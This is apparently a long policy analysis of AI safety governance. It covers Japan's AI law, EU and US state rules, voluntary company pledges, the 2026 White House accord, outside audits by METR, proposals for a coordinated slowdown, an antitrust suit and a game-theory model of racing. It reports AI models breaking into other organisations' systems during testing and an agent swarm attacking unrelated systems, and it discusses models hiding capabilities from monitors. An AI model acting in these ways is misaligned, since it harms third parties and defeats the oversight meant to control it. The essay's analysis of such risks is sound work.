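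These experiments were small and used students, and the survey is more than thirty years old. Pew now finds more trust in Japan than in the United States, so the gap that Yamagishi measured may have closed, or it may depend on the question. But newer evidence fits the theory in one respect. In Romano and colleagues' online prisoner's dilemma, where nobody could punish them, Japanese participants gave a smaller share than those from any other country.

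Yamagishi's result also fits poorly with the meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange, in which penalties worked better in trusting societies. In Yamagishi's experiment, penalties helped the less trusting group at least as much, so a society can evidently respond well to sanctions without being very trusting. One possible reason is that Japan has effective courts and strong civic norms, and Herrmann and colleagues found that people punish each other more usefully in such countries.

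A law without fines may not have to depend on trusting companies. Japanese ministries have long steered business through informal requests known as administrative guidance. A 1993 law forbids officials from treating a company worse for ignoring this guidance, but a company that will need the same officials next year may not want to rely on that protection.

As an invented example, suppose answering an inquiry costs a company 10 million yen, and the ministry's goodwill is worth 3 million yen a year to a domestic company and 0.5 million to a foreign one. If both expect to deal with the ministry for another ten years, refusing costs the domestic company 30 million yen and the foreign one 5 million. Only the domestic company answers, even if their managers are equally honest.

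### Foreign developers

The government expects the Act to apply to foreign businesses too, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*. But assurance depends on a company's ties to Japan, and many of the most capable models come from American companies. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the draft bill's new duties were apparently aimed at providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

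These companies do have some ties to Japan. The Japanese arms of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Google, took part in the working group's hearing on 11 November. Anthropic said that developers' voluntary efforts were insufficient, and it supported binding rules for the most advanced models. Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release. A developer that wants Japanese customers and a say in the rules has reason to attend and cooperate. But attending a hearing takes little effort and is a poor guide to whether the same company would hand over damaging information about a model.

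Having many customers in a country does not by itself create assurance. Japan is one of X's largest markets, yet the company did not answer the Cabinet Office promptly. A market gives a government influence over a company only if the government can restrict the company's access to it or customers will leave, and the AI Promotion Act does not let the government restrict access.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, told the group that if the rules did not cover services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. A rule that relies on assurance has the same defect, because it binds the companies with the most to lose at home and gives their foreign rivals an advantage.

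However, the Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures, so companies knew from the start that stricter rules could follow. Onoda's remark about legal measures made this threat explicit, but the threat was evidently too distant or too mild to persuade the companies that refused to cooperate.

### Penalties for refusing to answer

The working group's outline of 18 November would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. It covers models that could play a central part in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, including foreign models with a certain level of use in Japan. The outline still rejects regulation of AI development as such. A company would face a penalty for failing to report or for disobeying an order, but not simply for neglecting safety.

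In effect, the penalties would mainly help the government verify what companies are doing. At present, a company can hide a problem by ignoring a government inquiry. Under the outline, ignoring an inquiry would become an offence, and officials could order improvements once they knew what was wrong.

The outline gives no amounts, but Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. The fine alone would be small for a leading developer, which might rather pay it than reveal a serious flaw. Companies could even come to see a small fine as the price of refusing, as parents at the Israeli day-care centres did with the fine for late pickups. Inspections and the risk of prison would be harder to treat that way.

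Officials pointed to what AI could now do as the reason for the change of course. By June 2026 the government was revising its half-year-old AI plan with the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. A loss of trust between people does not explain the change, since Japan's trust score barely moved between 2020 and 2025.

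### Laws with fines

The European Union and several American states included fines in their AI laws from the beginning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026).

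| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, AI Promotion Act (2025) | Cooperate with the government | None |
| Japan, proposed amendment | Take safety measures, report serious harm | 100 million yen, for disobeying an order |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
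| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had such a requirement before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

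For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the highest European fine would be $600 million. The American maximum of $1 million is much closer to Japan's proposed $628,000. If racing ahead is worth hundreds of millions to a developer, a fine of $1 million or less will not turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The state laws may work mostly through published frameworks, which journalists, investors and courts can hold companies to.

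It is too early to say whether companies obey these laws better than they obey Japan's, because two of the state laws have not yet taken effect and California's is less than a year old.

### Whether strict AI laws follow low trust

AI laws do not appear to be stricter where trust is lower, although Aghion and colleagues' model, in which distrustful voters ask for more regulation, suggests they would be. The same EU law applies in Sweden and France, though trust is little more than half as common in France. South Korea's trust score is close to Japan's, but its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, includes small fines. Differences in trust between countries cannot explain why Illinois will require audits and California does not.

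With only six cases, a real link could easily go undetected, because a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Across 57 countries, the correlation between distrust and the number of steps needed to open a business was about 0.57. An equally strong link for AI laws would need at least 13 independent cases to reach significance.

There are far fewer than 13 independent cases, because the EU's 27 members made one decision together and the New York and Illinois laws resemble California's. The ranking also depends on what counts as strict. The EU has the largest fines, New York has a much shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois has the audit requirement.

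Other influences on these laws are easier to see than trust. Japan wanted to catch up in AI. In November 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months, out of consideration for large technology companies and the American government, according to ARC WATCHING's *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026). Comparing people who live under the same law, as Pinotti did for business regulation, would better test whether distrust makes voters want stricter AI rules, but it would not show whether governments adopt the rules voters want.

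## Voluntary safety pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Japan's AI law at least requires companies to cooperate. In the United States, several states have passed AI safety laws, but the federal government has relied mainly on promises that are not legally binding. Researchers have scored how well companies kept the White House commitments of 2023 and tracked which companies met the deadline in the Seoul commitments of 2024. Two agreements from autumn 2026 are too new to judge by results.

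### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised watermarks for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on their models, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

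Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question. They agreed in 76 per cent of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

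On average, companies met 53 per cent of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the commitments suited the early signatories' business better. The six highest scores belong to members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The table's averages for those six are calculated from the published scores.

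| Commitment | All 16 companies (%) | Six Frontier Model Forum members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92 | 100 |
| Public reporting | 64 | 81 |
| Research on risks to society | 55 | 75 |
| Information sharing | 53 | 83 |
| Red-teaming | 35 | 67 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35 | 50 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34 | 75 |
| Security of model weights | 23 | 44 |

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, whichever of the study's two averages is used. The study reports 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which gets no marks in the text but full marks in the detailed scores.

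The high score for watermarking is misleading because half of the companies make no models that produce images or sound, and most of those companies got full marks for a promise that didn't apply to them. Without the watermarking questions, the overall average falls from 53 to 47 per cent.

The scores measure what companies have published. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets zero, even though it may have good reason to keep quiet, since security details could help thieves. A company can also get credit for a published policy that it ignores. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything. For example, all 16 companies describe what their models can do, but they would probably do that anyway to sell them.

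### Seoul and the missed deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. They included the leading American companies, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, commits each company to define thresholds at which the risks from a model become intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would "not ... develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also had to publish a safety framework containing these thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

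Most of the 2023 commitments were to do extra work, such as testing or reporting, whereas in the Seoul commitments companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Companies give up nothing while their models are far from those thresholds, but a company could later have to forgo an entire generation of products.

Several companies published their frameworks just in time. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, the policy analyst Wildeford lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. But a company could publish on time and still leave out things it had promised to include. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment.

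The commitments set no penalty for failing to publish a safety framework, and some companies have not published one. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks the original companies and four that joined later in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had no framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

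### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the Seoul commitments, companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The commitments contain no exception for competitors' actions, but some companies have written one into their own frameworks. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but it must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change.

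The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, and that some of the companies had cited competitors' conduct. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change it had made in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

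The institute is not neutral, since it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several of its seven reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalises developers who release their model weights. These objections bear more on the grades than on the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

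Even a trustworthy developer could sensibly include a clause about rivals, promising to hold back only as long as they do. In the earlier assurance game, a developer that holds back while the other races gets 0, the worst result in the table. By including the clause, the developer admits that it does not trust its rivals enough to hold back unconditionally.

A company with a conditional safety pledge decides for itself whether a rival's conduct releases it from that pledge. Suppose six companies have made such pledges and all are behaving well, but each has a one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is not. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one relaxes its safeguards is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47 per cent. The other five would then have a real reason to relax theirs. (The numbers are invented, and companies that rely on the same rumours would tend to make the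 same mistakes.) Better information about rivals would make such errors rarer, so conditional pledges need verification more than unconditional ones do.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. President Trump and six technology executives responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign voluntary safety pledges in 2023, did not sign the accord.

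The accord is one page long and contains four commitments. Each company will put "robust internal controls" on its models and have an internal team monitor the risks. It will hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. It will also set up an independent board committee to examine the internal and external auditors' reports.

There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". The text leaves open whether the government will later turn the commitments into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

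Other reactions were mixed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard wanted legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the consequences when developers race. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they pledged.

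The government can still put pressure on a company that ignores the accord. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend a new model days after its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The FTC can also sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company could face legal consequences for falsely claiming in public that it had been audited, though perhaps not for breaking a promise to hire an auditor.

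But on the day of the signing Trump also promised never to "stifle" the technology, so a company might well doubt that the government would act. If a developer puts the chance of a serious response at one in ten and the damage from it at 5, in the units of the earlier example, its expected penalty is 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust could make restraint the better choice only if the penalty exceeded 1.

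### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until the task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement.

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
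| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Deadlines make a promise easier to check. By the new year, journalists will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have to say so or refuse to answer. In 2023 the companies promised outside red-teaming but set no deadline, so nobody could say when they had broken the promise.

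However, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards, and there is no deadline for completing an audit. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own minimum standards. If so, a cautious company with demanding standards could fail its audit while a careless company with weaker standards passes. Outside certification in the chemical industry had a similar weakness, because auditors checked that a company had a system for managing pollution but not how much it polluted.

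### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, that the accord does not specify auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

A developer could hire as its auditor the firm that helped design its safety controls, which would then be judging its own work. Or it could hire an unconnected firm but leave the model's most dangerous uses out of the contract. The auditor could then truthfully report that it found no serious problems, and customers might take this as approval of the whole system. An auditor that finds a problem may also face pressure to soften its report, because the developer pays the auditor and decides whether to renew the contract.

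Desai proposes that AI auditors meet minimum qualifications, disclose business ties, publish their methods and undergo outside checks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so such rules would probably bring it business. Still, the proposal addresses a real gap, and financial auditors work under similar rules.

Expertise is harder to define for AI than for accounting. Someone who can test whether a company follows its own procedures may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a specialist in model behaviour may never have audited a company. Desai thinks an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. A strict government accreditation rule adopted now might exclude the small research groups that know the most about dangerous models.

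### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR examine some of its safety claims, which gives an idea of what an outside auditor could add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, assesses the risk that the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Much of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It concluded that the risk was low as of July 2026.

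Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

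This matters more for future models than for the models under review. If a company is safe because its models are weak, that safety disappears as the models improve. An outside reader of the public report could have questioned Anthropic's reasoning, but could not have discovered what the missing examples showed about its monitoring.

For the October review, METR saw only the internal report, not the data behind it, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review's harsh wording also suggests that Anthropic was not using its veto to protect its image. But when companies have a veto, the public can't know how many unfavourable reviews they have blocked.

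METR had much more access for a second assessment in November, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July. Such thresholds are central to the Seoul commitments, and METR, an outside reviewer with access to the data, was less sure than Anthropic that the models were still below this one.

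METR could now tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. The reason is understandable, but rivals must now trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence. Competition thus limits how much one developer can learn about another, much as fears for trade secrets and military research did in the talks on biological weapons.

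Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting records for METR, staff noticed a batch the search had missed that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

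METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in accepting outside review more than six months before the accord. METR assessed the danger that AI agents working inside the companies could act against them. xAI and Nvidia did not take part, so the promise of an outside auditor may be a bigger change for them.

### The Paris Call

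On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to alert each other to serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the pledge sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

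The Paris Call is weaker on limits than the Seoul commitments of two and a half years earlier, in which companies promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them. Its promise of alerts may be more useful, because a developer that learns how a rival's model escaped its controls can check its own systems for the same weakness, and benefits from doing so whether or not it trusts the rival. But sharing alerts requires developers to admit their failures to competitors and governments. The words "where appropriate" also let each signatory decide how much testing it needs.

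### The case for pledges

Companies can sign a pledge in weeks, while a law may take years. They can also change a pledge quickly if it works badly, which matters when nobody knows yet which safety measures work. Wildeford contrasts this flexibility with a 1970 American law meant to protect the environment, whose reviews sometimes delay clean energy projects for more than four years. If companies try a practice first, legislators can see whether it works before making it compulsory.

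Airlines adopted safety practices through their associations, and the government later wrote many of them into its rules. AI may be following the same path. Companies began to publish safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California has required the largest developers to do so since January 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but expected that governments would have to add regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

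A pledge can also affect negligence lawsuits without any new law. The person suing has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by what other companies in the industry do. Once most developers test their models for a certain danger, a developer that skips the test is easier to sue. But if the leading developers weaken their promises together, they may also lower the standard that a court would apply to them.

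Wildeford thinks pledges will not be enough, partly because companies can withdraw them when conditions change. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in early 2025 it dropped the promise, citing competition and world politics. AI is also developing much faster than aviation did. Aviation had decades to turn its customs into law, and its engineers could learn from each crash, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no opportunity to learn.

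### Whether companies keep only the cheap promises

A common objection to pledges is that companies keep only the promises that are easy to keep. Individual items in the study by Wang and colleagues allow a rough test of this claim.

| Promise from 2023 | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
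| Report unsuitable uses of a model | 15 |
| Advance research on AI safety | 12 |
| Red-team models internally | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every danger on the White House's list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The promises at the top of the table support the reply. Describing a model's abilities advertises it, and all 16 companies kept the promise to join a forum by belonging to one government consortium. Thorough testing takes money and skilled staff, and few companies showed that they had done it.

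But cost does not explain everything. Helping citizens understand AI would be cheap and good publicity, yet no company earned the point for it. A large company can afford to reward people for reporting flaws, but half of the 16 had no record of doing so for AI. Twelve companies did safety research, which can be expensive, though a company could earn that point without spending much. The six Frontier Model Forum members averaged 67 per cent for red-teaming, compared with 50 per cent for work on society's greatest challenges. The reply therefore describes the smaller signatories better than the leading developers.

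Companies also often say little about their more demanding promises. A company has to publish something to keep a promise to report, but it can protect its model weights or brief the government without telling the public. We therefore can't tell from public documents alone whether a company with a low score did little or disclosed little. The external auditors could find out if their contracts allow them to check.

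The Seoul commitments provide better evidence because the companies themselves published the changes. Four leading developers have since weakened their promise to stop development, the most demanding pledge any of the companies has made, but they kept the much easier promise to publish a framework. Mistral and Zhipu did not publish one, even though it would have taken them little effort.

OpenAI also accepted a setback on 28 September 2026, the day before the accord, when it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to halt a release, although releasing the model might also have hurt OpenAI, given the public alarm about hacking.

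Basu recounts that on the day of that interview, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. OpenAI seems to have ignored a danger when few people knew about it, but held back a model when it was under national scrutiny. If publicity made the difference, it could not have helped with the earlier warnings, which the public did not yet know about.

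## The 2026 proposals for AI companies to slow down together

A company that promises to be cautious only while its rivals are could keep that promise more easily if they all slowed down at once. In September 2026 the leaders of four competing AI developers said they wanted a slower pace, and one of them published a plan.

### What the four leaders endorsed

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed the plan soon after one of the company's researchers resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI models had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within 6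 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Under Amodei's proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. The models of 2023, when campaigners called for a pause, were too weak for that.

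*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the replies to the essay on the day it appeared, 12 September. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. These were short posts on social media, and the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" means.

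Under Amodei's plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, a step it can take alone. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

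Little of this depends on companies trusting each other. The evaluators are there to check whether companies keep their promises, and Amodei asked governments to require other frontier developers to admit evaluators too.

### Agreements with China

Amodei described several levels of international agreement, which ABC News lists from most to least feasible. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. Finally, they could set a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

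The easiest agreement to sign may not be easy to check. A state that used AI to design a biological weapon could hide the work as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat. A speed limit on AI development would also be hard to check, because measuring how much a model is helping its developers is much harder than counting missiles or even chips.

Without China, American companies can also slow down only so far. Berkowitz reports that, according to Amodei, Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more than their lead. If the lead were nine months, for example, they could not gain the extra year that Amodei hoped for unless China slowed down too. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a modest start, but it needs little trust because both countries benefit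 from early warnings.

### The antitrust suit

American competition law makes it risky for rivals even to discuss a common pace. A company can legally slow down on its own, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could be one.

Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They want an injunction and three times their losses.

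The plaintiffs say the companies made the agreement "in public", and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. According to Stan, they also cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. The argument for an agreement is weak, since a few approving posts don't commit anyone to a particular speed. The talks between the companies could matter more if they produced such a commitment.

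The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended on grounds of public safety. It held that competitors cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies could reply that they want to compete on safety, but a limit on the pace of progress looks more like the engineers' ban than a common safety test does.

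Rivals who want to trust each other usually start by talking, but AI companies' conversations about slowing down could be used as evidence against them. If Congress ordered every developer to slow down, each could comply without making an agreement with the others. Government enforcement would then make cooperation possible, as well as punish companies that refuse.

### Two companies and a safety threshold

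The lawsuit's premise is that the companies have something to gain from slowing down together. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when this is true of two companies that care only about profit. Each company's capability grows at a speed the company chooses, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

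There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters strike, depends only on the leader's capability, so a company that is behind cannot reduce the danger by slowing down.

A company's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if both advance at full speed than if neither does.

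For example, suppose g is 0.5, α − β is 0.04 and the companies discount future profits at a rate r of 0.10 a year. Both start at the safety threshold, earning 1 a year each. If either passes the threshold, the hazard is a constant 0.03, or about a 3 per cent chance of disaster per year.

If both companies pace themselves by advancing at the same speed as the threshold, their profits grow by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 a year without any risk, and each company is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5. If both race, their profits grow by 0.04 a year, but the hazard of 0.03 reduces the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would. Each is then worth 1/(0.10 + 0.03 − 0.04) = 11.1, so both are better off pacing. Racing adds 0.02 to their growth, so pacing is better whenever the hazard is above 0.02.

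### When expectations decide the outcome

Two companies that would both rather pace may still race, because neither can make the other slow down. To see when this happens, suppose α is 0.08, so that β is 0.04. If a company is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens, it loses 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 of growth by slowing to the speed of the threshold. That is twice what it would lose if both slowed down, because the rival gives up nothing in return. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.04, and only until the rival catches up.

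| Hazard | What the companies can do in equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Only race | Slowing down costs more than it saves, even if both do it |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | Race or pace | Slowing down pays if the other company does it too |
| Above 0.04 | Only pace | A company in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

In an equilibrium, neither company can do better by changing only its own strategy. Fudenberg and Koh show that with a constant hazard, the lower cut-off is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper cut-off is (1 − g)α. Faster safety progress lowers both. If g were 0.9, the companies would have to give up only a tenth of their speed, so the cut-offs would be 0.004 and 0.008.

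Trust can probably matter most when the hazard is moderate, although this is an inference because the model does not include trust. When the hazard is low, a company races even if it is sure that its rival would hold back. When the hazard is high, the leader has a reason to slow down even without that assurance. In between, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the assurance game with two developers.

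But the companies in the model can also see and respond to what their rivals do. The table below shows what one company would be worth if both had to make a single, permanent choice, with a hazard of 0.03.

| One company's value | The other paces forever | The other races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Paces | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Races | 14.3 | 11.1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Pacing can last in the model only because when one company starts to race, its rival soon does too, and the first company ends up with 11.1 instead of 14.3. That threat works as a penalty, although no regulator imposes it.

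### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

A company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before each company's progress becomes visible. During the delay, a company can race while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival notices, the racing company has a lead it will never lose, because both companies then race at the same speed.

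With the numbers above, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 8.2 years. The limit is this long because the example describes a slow-moving industry, in which racing raises profits by 4 per cent a year. If growth, discounting and danger were all ten times as fast, the limit would be about ten months.

The same numbers give a rough idea of how much trust the companies need. Suppose each chooses between racing from the start and pacing until it sees the other race. Each still gets 12.5 if both pace, and 11.1 if both race. The last column shows how confident a company must be that its rival will pace for pacing to be the better choice.

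| Years before a race becomes visible | Value to a company that races against a pacing rival | Value to a company that paces against a racing rival | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | None |
| 1 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 0.58 |
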